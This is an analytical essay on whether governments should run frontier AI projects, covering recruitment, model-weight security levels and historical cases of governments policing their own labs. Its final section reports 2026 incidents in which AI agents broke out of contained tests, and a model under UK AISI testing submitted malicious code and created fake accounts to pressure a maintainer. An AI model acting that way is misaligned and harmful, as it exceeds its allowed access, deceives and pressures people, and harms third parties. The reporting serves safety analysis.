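The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work to Britain's AISI with much less money. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), though that sum probably covers several years.

AISI's pay ceiling of £145,000 (about $195,000) is almost the same as the American civil service ceiling. It is more competitive in Britain, where private salaries are generally lower. Even so, the American government's weaker recruiting record is probably due more to its small budget and changes of direction than to its pay scale.

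A researcher who gives up millions of dollars for a mission needs some confidence that the next minister will not change it. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs its parent agency, became acting head. The Trump administration had already shifted the agency's emphasis from safety to standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Like CAISI, AISI has changed its name, but it has survived under three prime ministers from two parties.

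### Nationality and security clearance

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a former research group, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. So more than 60 per cent probably grew up in other countries, although some have since become American citizens.

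Most US civil service jobs go only to citizens, and so do nearly all security clearances. A secret American project that applied these rules strictly would shut out many of the people who built the private models. Governments have good reason to screen staff, because an employee can steal secrets that no outsider could reach. But they have made exceptions for talented people. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy.

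Britain is more flexible, since AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. But Britain's two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence there, and the highest level usually requires ten. GovInsider notes that this can stop foreign experts from sharing their knowledge in classified meetings. If a British frontier project required vetting for everyone with access to its model weights, an engineer who moved from California might wait two years to start the job. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, frontier training runs would use 25 times as much compute by then.

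An allied project could widen its pool of candidates if its members accepted one another's clearances. Private labs may also lose some of their hiring advantage. If the clearance requirements that the NSA is considering for cryptography work spread to other AI research, private labs would have to turn away some of the same candidates as a public project.

### Departures over safety in 2026

More people may now be willing to leave the private labs. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, one of several prominent exits as safety concerns grew (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. His *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend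 too little on safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with similar fears.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

The same month, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked others to leave frontier AI companies. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, mainly that insiders have far more information and resources. He also quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted the race as unavoidable and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

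Yoshua Bengio has invited people who leave the AI labs to join organisations such as LawZero, his Montreal non-profit, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Governments may be able to fund jobs for these people in this way without making them civil servants.

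Known departures are few, however, and mostly involve people who worked on safety, ethics or policy. A public lab would also need engineers who run training jobs. People who resign because they think frontier development is too dangerous may not want to do it for a government either. A project that put safety first, such as the European institute that Juijn and colleagues propose, might attract them. A Manhattan Project-style effort to beat China to AGI probably would not, because it would repeat what they objected to. If such people left companies to join a public lab, those companies would have fewer employees arguing for caution.

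### AI systems that do the research

A public lab may soon need fewer people. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a model can lead a piece of work without replacing the person who used to do it. But the increase was large enough that a government planning a lab of 3,000 people for 2029 may be planning for too many engineers.

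A public lab that used AI to automate engineering work would still need people to choose the experiments and judge the results. It would also need good AI, and the leading labs can use their best models before anyone outside can buy access to them. The public lab would have to rent a rival's older model, which would give the rival leverage over it, or run an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. Automation therefore makes the shortage of engineers less serious for a public lab but increases the advantage of the companies it is trying to catch.

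### Does hiring from the labs slow them down?

Hiring researchers from a private company would probably strengthen a public lab more than it would slow the company. If 40 people left a company of 4,000 for a public lab of 400, the company would lose 1 per cent of its staff and the public lab would grow by 10 per cent. The recruits would also bring years of knowledge about which expensive experiments had failed. The company could replace most of them within months, and its chips would keep running in the meantime.

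OpenAI suffered a much greater loss when the founders of Anthropic left around the end of 2020. It still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, though nobody knows how fast it would have moved if they had stayed. Their departure also led to a second frontier lab, which now competes with OpenAI.

A public lab that recruited in the same way would probably spread know-how more than it slowed anyone down, especially if it published its methods, as EFAI intends to. Private labs would lose more if the government hired whole teams of research leaders, or if AI automated so much routine work that a few people's judgement became the main limit on progress. Recruits to a testing body such as AISI are less likely to spread know-how, because they use it to find faults in models rather than to train a competing one.

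## Protecting the project from theft and sabotage

A country that cannot hire a frontier lab's researchers may try to steal their work. The most damaging loss for a public project would be its model weights. Training a frontier model costs billions, but a thief could run a stolen copy for little more than the price of chips and electricity. In *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warns that a thief could also remove the safety training that developers add before release.

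Theft would undo the control that makes a public project attractive. If the project found a dangerous use for its model, the government could order its own staff to stop, but a foreign agency with a stolen copy could keep using the model.

Research methods are also valuable, and harder to guard because they are in people's heads as well as on computers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Lab researchers believe that a single method can sometimes make training ten times more efficient. A rival who learned such a method could repeat a €4.8 billion training run for about €480 million.

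The project would also have to guard against sabotage. A rival that could not catch up might try to damage the project's data centres and chips, or tamper with the training data to make the model unreliable. Thiergart expects sabotage to become much more tempting once AI does most AI research, because even a short delay could then decide who leads.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the usual standard for protecting weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, which sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources and lists what a lab would need to stop each group. Each group corresponds to a security level, and a lab at one level must also meet the requirements of all the levels below it.

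| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
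| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervised access for everyone |

A leading state can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but it reserves the kind in SL5 for a handful of targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. That budget is less than a fifth of the cost of the training run above, so a state might consider the attack good value.

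The hardware limits in SL4 rely on the size of the weights, which take up terabytes of storage. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the only link out of the guarded network carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying them all would take about 230 days, which gives the guards time to notice. The same link could carry roughly 17,000 words of the model's answers every second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with a billion users. A public lab that served few people could therefore isolate its weights much more easily than OpenAI can.

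Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would get in the way of legitimate work. The experts disagreed even more about the top levels in general. At the extremes, some thought SL3 protections would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The draft standard aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

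### How well private labs guard their models

OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not keep out a determined state. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

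In an August risk report, Anthropic itself described sophisticated insiders and some state attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer was secure enough against them. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the company fully meets SL3, not whether it could stop a capable state.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Her estimate was informal, but together with the newer reviews it suggests that the leading labs have made slow progress. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. Getting into an employee's account falls far short of copying the weights, but a state has far more resources than Hacktron.

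### "America's Superintelligence Project"

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for involving the state. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces soldiers. They concluded that the Chinese government had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, and advised readers to assume that China knew all the labs' research methods and had passed them to its own AI companies.

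The public cases they cite support a weaker claim, that Chinese spies and hackers target American technology companies and sometimes succeed. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. Chinese hackers targeted OpenAI employees with deceptive emails, and others obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data. None of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

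The stronger claims rest on sources whom Harris and Harris mostly do not name. Lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and a former defence official agreed that China had severely penetrated the labs. Readers cannot check these accounts, and the published version has many redactions. Security professionals and unhappy employees may also be inclined to expect the worst, but they are among the people most likely to know. Successful spying also often stays secret. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the public had never heard about most of the top-level state attacks they knew of.

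In September 2026, three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through "distillation", or training one model on another's answers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is weak evidence that the companies don't already have these models' weights, since they would have less need for distillation if they did. But Chinese intelligence agencies might have stolen weights that they have not shared.

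Harris and Harris are more convincing about why private labs underinvest in security. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company's leaders understood the danger but feared that stronger security would slow them down and lose them the race. He expected the government to impose a light penalty at most for a breach. He was guessing about his former employer, but the incentive is real, because a lab bears the full burden of its security while the public bears much of the harm if a dangerous model gets out.

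Harris and Harris recommend building new data centres in remote places, designed with help from intelligence agencies. They want faster and more thorough vetting, American suppliers for critical equipment, and public money for security and for research on controlling AI. The Department of Energy would probably oversee the project. They also argue that the government must disrupt Chinese AI projects, because no defence is perfect. This is the riskiest part of their plan, as they partly acknowledge, because it could lead China to retaliate against the data centres the project is meant to protect.

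Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project well from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore prefer a partnership in which private labs build the AI while the government supervises and handles security. Their evidence is much stronger for having the government secure the project than for having it run the lab.

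### What a government can add

Intelligence agencies can warn a lab about foreign operations that it could not discover by itself. Harris and Harris want regular briefings for the labs and a quick way to declassify useful warnings. Private labs can gain some of this expertise by hiring former intelligence officers, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But hiring former officers does not give a lab access to new intelligence.

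Governments can also vet employees more deeply than companies can. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose five grades of private vetting, with closer monitoring for people who have more access, but they doubt this would be enough for SL5 without government involvement. But the existing American system is slow and narrows the pool of recruits. Harris and Harris say it also misses public information, and that a criminal record in one county may stay unknown after someone moves to another.

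A secure site would take longer to provide. According to Harris and Harris, several teams have studied whether they could upgrade an existing data centre to resist top-priority state attacks, and their preliminary conclusion was that they could not. A government that absorbed the labs to get their compute would therefore get chips housed in buildings it could not properly secure. It would have to pay for new buildings. It might also have to replace the chips, because the draft standard calls for protections inside the hardware that manufacturers need years to develop.

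The supply chain is even harder to secure because American data centres use many Chinese components, some of which have no other supplier. The government could guarantee purchases from new factories at home or in allied countries, as it does for some military equipment, but those factories would take years to build. Thiergart thinks there isn't time to build them and that other safeguards must make up for components that can't be fully trusted.

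This security would slow the research. Secret programmes often divide work into compartments, so that each person knows only what their own job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the main way to protect research methods. The highest levels of protection could also mean isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. Thiergart thinks compartments as strict as those in most secret American programmes would make AI research far too slow. One expert told Harris and Harris that even reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment.

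A remote site would also put off some staff. Thiergart doubts that many frontier engineers would move to the desert to live near a data centre. Harris and Harris expect many of the best to accept it because they see their work as a calling. The scientists who moved to Los Alamos, the remote laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, partly support this view. But they were working in wartime and did not have competing offers like the millions OpenAI could pay engineers to stay in San Francisco.

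### How well governments keep secrets

At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union, although the army guarded the site and censored its mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was a teenager when he began passing information. Investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, and prosecutors never charged Hall.

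Los Alamos also had to choose between secrecy and speed. General Groves wanted the scientists to know only what they needed for their own tasks, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where they could discuss the whole problem. The meetings probably helped the scientists finish the bomb sooner, and they gave Fuchs more to report.

Secrecy hid the Manhattan Project from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union. Historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by only a year or two, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stealing model weights would save a country much more time, because it could use them almost immediately if it had enough suitable chips.

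Hackers have also targeted the government's own vetting files. In 2015 the US government discovered that they had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials blamed China, which denied it. The forms listed relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which a spy service could use to find people it can pressure. A public AI project that vetted its staff thoroughly would have to guard its vetting files almost as carefully as its model weights.

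Intelligence agencies have lost secrets too. In 2016 an unknown group began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The following year, attackers used one of these tools to spread the WannaCry software to about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The NSA's rules for its own staff did not constrain people who had downloaded the tools.

These cases probably make governments look worse than they are, because the secrets they keep do not make the news. A government that took AI security seriously would probably do better than labs at SL3, whose security is not designed to stop states. But it would be unwise to rely on keeping a model secret for many years. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national project prepare for the theft of its weights, as it would for other emergencies.

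### Open science and guarded weights

CERN must make its results available, and EFAI's founders have also promised open science. RAND notes that a laboratory has no reason to guard its copies of model weights it has released. It saves a great deal of money on security but gives up control over who uses the model. It still needs to protect its equipment from sabotage and its training data from tampering.

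A project could publish its safety research and keep its weights secret. That would work for many subjects, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, but some discoveries would be hard to classify. For example, a better way to understand what happens inside a model might make it safer and also show how to train it more cheaply. Publishing that discovery in full would give rivals the cheaper method, but withholding it entirely would deny private labs the safety benefit and make it harder for outsiders to check the project's work.

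It would be safer for an open laboratory to separate sensitive work from the start, with its own building and staff, even if that part were small at first. Withholding hazardous results from publication would not be enough, because researchers talk to one another long before they publish. If the laboratory waited until it made a dangerous discovery, it would already have visitors, shared computers and staff unused to keeping secrets.

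Selling access creates a similar difficulty, because customers can collect a model's answers and use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. A project that needed income from customers could watch for suspicious use and limit how much each customer could ask, but only closing the service would remove the risk completely.

### More members, more people with access

Each country that joins a project brings money and legitimacy, but it may also expect access for its own scientists and officials. Some of RAND's experts thought that to protect its weights, a lab had to limit direct access to a few dozen people at most, though others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. If a project set the limit at 30 and each of the nine founders of Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" asked for three places, only three would be left for everyone else.

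Countries can share control of a model without each holding a copy of its weights. A member could vote on how the project uses the model, and its scientists could study it through software that lets them run experiments but not download the weights. Members would have to trust the country that hosts the project. An ally without a copy would have few options if the host shut it out, as the United States shut Britain out of nuclear weapons work after the Second World War.

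Giving copies of a model to partners has led to leaks before, even with no spies involved. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in 2023, and within about a week the weights were on the public internet. The French company Mistral later said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models.

A project's security also depends on the weakest vetting among its members. The Americans relied on Britain's assurances about Fuchs. Excluding the British would have kept him out of Los Alamos, but Hall and the other known spies there were Americans. A small group of countries with common vetting rules could therefore be safer than a single country with careless ones.

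### One guarded target or several weaker ones?

Moving frontier development into a single project could reduce the risk of theft, because a thief facing several labs with equally good models needs to succeed at only one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five such labs has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project would attract more attackers, but even if its annual chance of losing its weights were 20 per cent, the overall risk of theft would be about half as high.

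Sabotage, by contrast, is a greater risk to a single project than to five labs. If the same numbers applied to attacks that shut down a lab, one attack on the single project would have a 20 per cent chance of stopping the country's frontier work, while the chance of losing all five labs in the same year would be 1 in 100,000. The real chance would be higher, because the labs share suppliers and cloud companies, but five labs would still be much harder to stop than one.

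Protecting weights from theft favours one large site, but that is also where sabotage would do the most damage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues would keep each copy of the most sensitive weights inside a single facility and restrict what passes between sites, which might rule out training across several places. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between distant data centres would be too vulnerable to use. A guarded backup of the weights elsewhere could reduce the danger from sabotage, but the project would still have no spare data centre unless it paid for a second one.

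A government could not hide the project's site the way the US hid the purpose of the Manhattan Project's plants. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its electricity use would reveal it. China would know about the project from the beginning and could speed up its own work or try to interfere.

A merged project would also bring all the labs' research methods together, so one well-placed spy could learn more than at any single company. The project could keep its teams apart, but would then lose some of the benefit of merging. This is one reason to agree with Hadshar and Davidson that a single project's effect on security is unclear.

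A well-guarded public lab that operated beside private ones would do little to prevent theft, because a thief could target a company with a similar model and weaker security. If the public lab joined the five labs in the example and had only a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights, the chance of a theft from at least one lab would rise slightly, to about 42 per cent.

If the government instead helped the five private labs halve their risk to 5 per cent each, the total risk would fall to about 23 per cent, close to the figure for the single project. No single attack could then stop all the work. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules, to labs that reach a certain security level. This would work like a funding condition, but a lab that could do without a research grant might still accept it, because electricity is much harder to replace than money.

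## Whether governments police their own laboratories well

Even if a government prevented the theft of its AI models, it would still have to protect the public from its own lab's mistakes. Supporters expect a public lab to do this better than a company would. A public lab has no investors or sales targets, so nobody makes money by releasing a model before testing is finished, and the government can stop work it funds.

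Supporters of a public project also argue that it would face less domestic competition. Private labs have published rules about when they would pause, but a company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful rival. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if that happened. A single government project could set one list of danger signs and pause when they appeared, without losing ground to another domestic lab.

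This case for public labs assumes that profit is the main reason organisations take risks, that officials have something to fear if they break the rules, and that a government will use its power to stop its own work.

### Deadlines without shareholders

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers at NASA, a government agency with no shareholders, wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see foam strikes as a repair problem. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

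The official investigators blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. The White House and Congress had lost patience with the station's costs and were watching to see whether NASA would keep its promise, so some of the pressure came from the funders. The investigators also found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

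Military rivalry can be worse than a launch date because it also gives governments a reason for secrecy. At Hanford, in Washington State, the US government made plutonium for its bombs. In the 1940s, operators processed reactor fuel early to get the plutonium sooner, before most of the fuel's radioactive iodine had decayed, and the iodine drifted over farms and towns. In December 1949, they deliberately released thousands of curies of iodine in a secret experiment, probably to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production.

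People living nearby learned of these releases only in 1986, when the government published about 19,000 pages of records. A federal study later found no clear link between the estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the operators could not have known that in 1949. Underground tanks at the site have also leaked about a million gallons of radioactive waste. Many residents sued the contractors that had run Hanford, and taxpayers paid because the government had agreed to cover the contractors' liability.

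A public AI lab would have deadlines too, such as a budget vote, an election or a promise to build AGI before another country does. An open European research institute would probably face much less of this pressure than a Manhattan Project-style effort.

### Fines that taxpayers pay

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested whether public bodies obey safety rules as well as companies do, by comparing public and private facilities that did similar work under the same American environmental laws. For air pollution, they studied 3,102 power plants (11 per cent government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 per cent government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities (89 per cent government-owned) that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for size, local income, state, past violations and other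 factors.

| Facilities | Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Breaking air pollution rules during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals | Serious ("high-priority") violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals | Any punishment after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Power plants and hospitals | Fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
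| Water utilities | Health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities | Monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Water utilities | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

These percentage differences are small in absolute terms. About 5 per cent of the plants and hospitals committed a serious air pollution violation in a given year, and public ownership raised the chance of one by about one percentage point. A public water utility committed about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one extra violation every fifty years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

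They offer a plausible explanation for the pattern. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to fund it. Punishment is also less useful against a public body. A fine on a town's water utility falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't close the utility without cutting off their water. The US Navy is an extreme case, since no environmental regulator could shut it down.

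Newer evidence suggests that public managers do respond to enforcement. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises a study by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities that discharged wastewater in six states between 1997 and 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, while action against private facilities had no significant effect. Municipal sewage works broke pollution limits more often than private facilities, but other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke them less often. Public managers may care about their reputations or the public good even when a fine costs them nothing personally.

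We can't use these numbers to estimate how much more often a public AI lab would break its rules. Most of the public utilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study belonged to local governments, which may struggle to pay for repairs. A national AI lab would have far more money, so it would have less excuse for neglecting safety. But it would also have more powerful political supporters, and officials who are reluctant to fine a town's waterworks would probably be much more reluctant to suspend a president's favourite project.

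A government can also waive rules that obstruct its own projects. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Tennessee Valley Authority could not finish its Tellico Dam because it threatened an endangered fish. Congress exempted the dam the next year. Governments can also make exceptions to funding conditions. When the US government paused funding for certain risky virus experiments in 2014, NIH exempted several of the 18 affected projects within months.

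Governments do sometimes stop their own projects. In 1993 Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator in Texas after spending about $2 billion on it. It did so mainly because the cost kept rising, which legislators could see in every budget. The danger of an AI model is much harder to see, and a lab that stayed within its budget might never face a serious vote on whether to continue.

### When profit rewards safety

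Nuclear power offers some evidence on whether profit makes operators careless. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers (Davis and Wolfram, 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Regulators had set the utilities' electricity prices to cover their costs, but the independent producers sold power at market prices and earned nothing from a reactor that was not running. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

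Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. Suppose yearly incidents fell from four to two at each reactor sold and from four to three at each one kept. The estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer incident a year per reactor, not two, because incidents also fell by one at the reactors that weren't sold.

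Hausman used several measures of safety, including fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, but the estimates are imprecise because serious incidents were rare. The reactors also produced more electricity. In a summary for general readers, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners maintained their plants better because an accident could shut down a reactor and cost them a lot of revenue.

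The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with her data and methods. They looked only at emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest conclusion is that the sales did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous.

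This shows that profit need not undermine safety if accidents are expensive for the operator. Hausman stresses that this depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, and that owners would otherwise do too little to prevent accidents because they would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. The comparison does not test state ownership, because most of the utilities that kept their reactors were also private companies.

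AI companies do not yet face a regulator that could suspend all of a lab's models after an accident. Such a suspension would have cost Anthropic about $185 million in revenue a day in the third quarter of 2026, which would be a strong reason to prevent accidents. A public lab with a fixed budget and no customers could pause whenever its staff were worried without losing revenue, but its managers would also have less to fear from an accident that forced it to stop.

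### The Atomic Energy Commission's double role

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making weapons, encourage a civilian industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the regulator's own account, concludes that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency.

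The conflict appeared early. In 1955 commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power at birth. The next year a group of utilities asked permission to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts had reservations, but the commission approved construction. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was hurt.

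The AEC lost much of its remaining credibility over emergency cooling, the system meant to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. After some small-scale tests failed, the commission issued temporary rules in June 1971. Walker and Wellock think it acted hastily, to avoid alarming the public or delaying licences, instead of admitting how uncertain its experts were. Scientists at its own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. The public hearings that followed took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. Activists accused the AEC of suppressing information and intimidating staff who disagreed.

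By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in response. President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974, and the two agencies that replaced it began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC was one, and the other, now part of the Department of Energy, took over research and the weapons plants. The NRC got no general authority over Hanford, so the government separated regulation from promotion for private reactors but kept policing most of its own nuclear sites.

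Closer scrutiny of private reactors may have made them safer. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that operating licence reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before July 1971, when a court ordered the AEC to examine environmental effects properly. Reviews already under way at the time averaged 46 months. A 10 per cent longer review was associated with about 4 per cent fewer minor safety incidents reported each month afterwards.

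Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement, because other differences between the reactors might explain it. His data also show scrutiny increasing from about 1970, well before Congress split the AEC. Courts, state governments and protesters had already begun to challenge the agency. They could do so because the reactors were civilian and their licensing was public, whereas Hanford's neighbours did not know what to challenge.

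### Two good records

The strongest case for a government operator is Naval Reactors, the office that designs and oversees the nuclear engines of American submarines and aircraft carriers. Its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without what the Navy counts as a reactor accident. However, when the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the crew had probably lost power because the reactor shut itself down after a leak elsewhere in the boat.

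Naval Reactors worked for the AEC as well as the Navy, and faced the same Soviet competition as Hanford. Yet its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, put safety ahead of ships' schedules and insisted on hearing from engineers who disagreed. He ran the office for more than thirty years. His successors normally serve eight-year terms, long enough to outlast most of the politicians and admirals who might want to hurry them. The office is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it can't pass problems on to another agency.

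The Navy also suffers many of the consequences of its own mistakes. Its sailors live a short walk from the reactor, and a serious accident could lead ports around the world to turn its ships away. At Hanford, the harm fell on strangers, took years to appear and stayed secret, so the operators had much less reason to prevent it.

CERN published its safety reasoning when some people feared that its Large Hadron Collider, which it switched on in 2008, might create a black hole or another object that could destroy the Earth. Physicists published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008, arguing mainly that cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Outside scientists reviewed the second report, and CERN's council endorsed it. Critics objected that several of the physicists who wrote it worked at CERN, but anyone could check the argument,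 and other physicists did.

Nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets and shut it down for more than a year. The reviews had addressed catastrophes, not ordinary engineering faults. CERN investigated and published its findings.

Naval Reactors keeps its work secret and CERN does not, so openness alone cannot explain their safety records. In both, technical experts had enough authority to delay the work, and the organisation stood to lose a great deal from an accident. The experts also understood the science well. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave, and physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence that CERN's were safe. AI researchers have no comparable natural experiment to show that a more capable model will be safe. A public AI lab could adopt Rickover's authority and CERN's published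 reviews, but it would still lack their understanding of the science.

### The AI security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that was meant to be contained. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. It reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

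A public body had the same kind of trouble, also in July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and the test ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

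AISI studies dangerous AI, has no investors and sells nothing. If it can let a model reach a third party's software, commercial pressure cannot be the only cause of such failures. Testers at both public and private organisations underestimated what a capable model might do with a connection to the outside world.

The incidents do not show whether public or private testers are more careful. The companies had more incidents, but they probably run many more tests, and nobody has published the totals needed to compare the rates. AISI is far smaller than a frontier lab and did not build the model it was testing. A public frontier project would run its own models every day, so there would be many more chances for something to go wrong.

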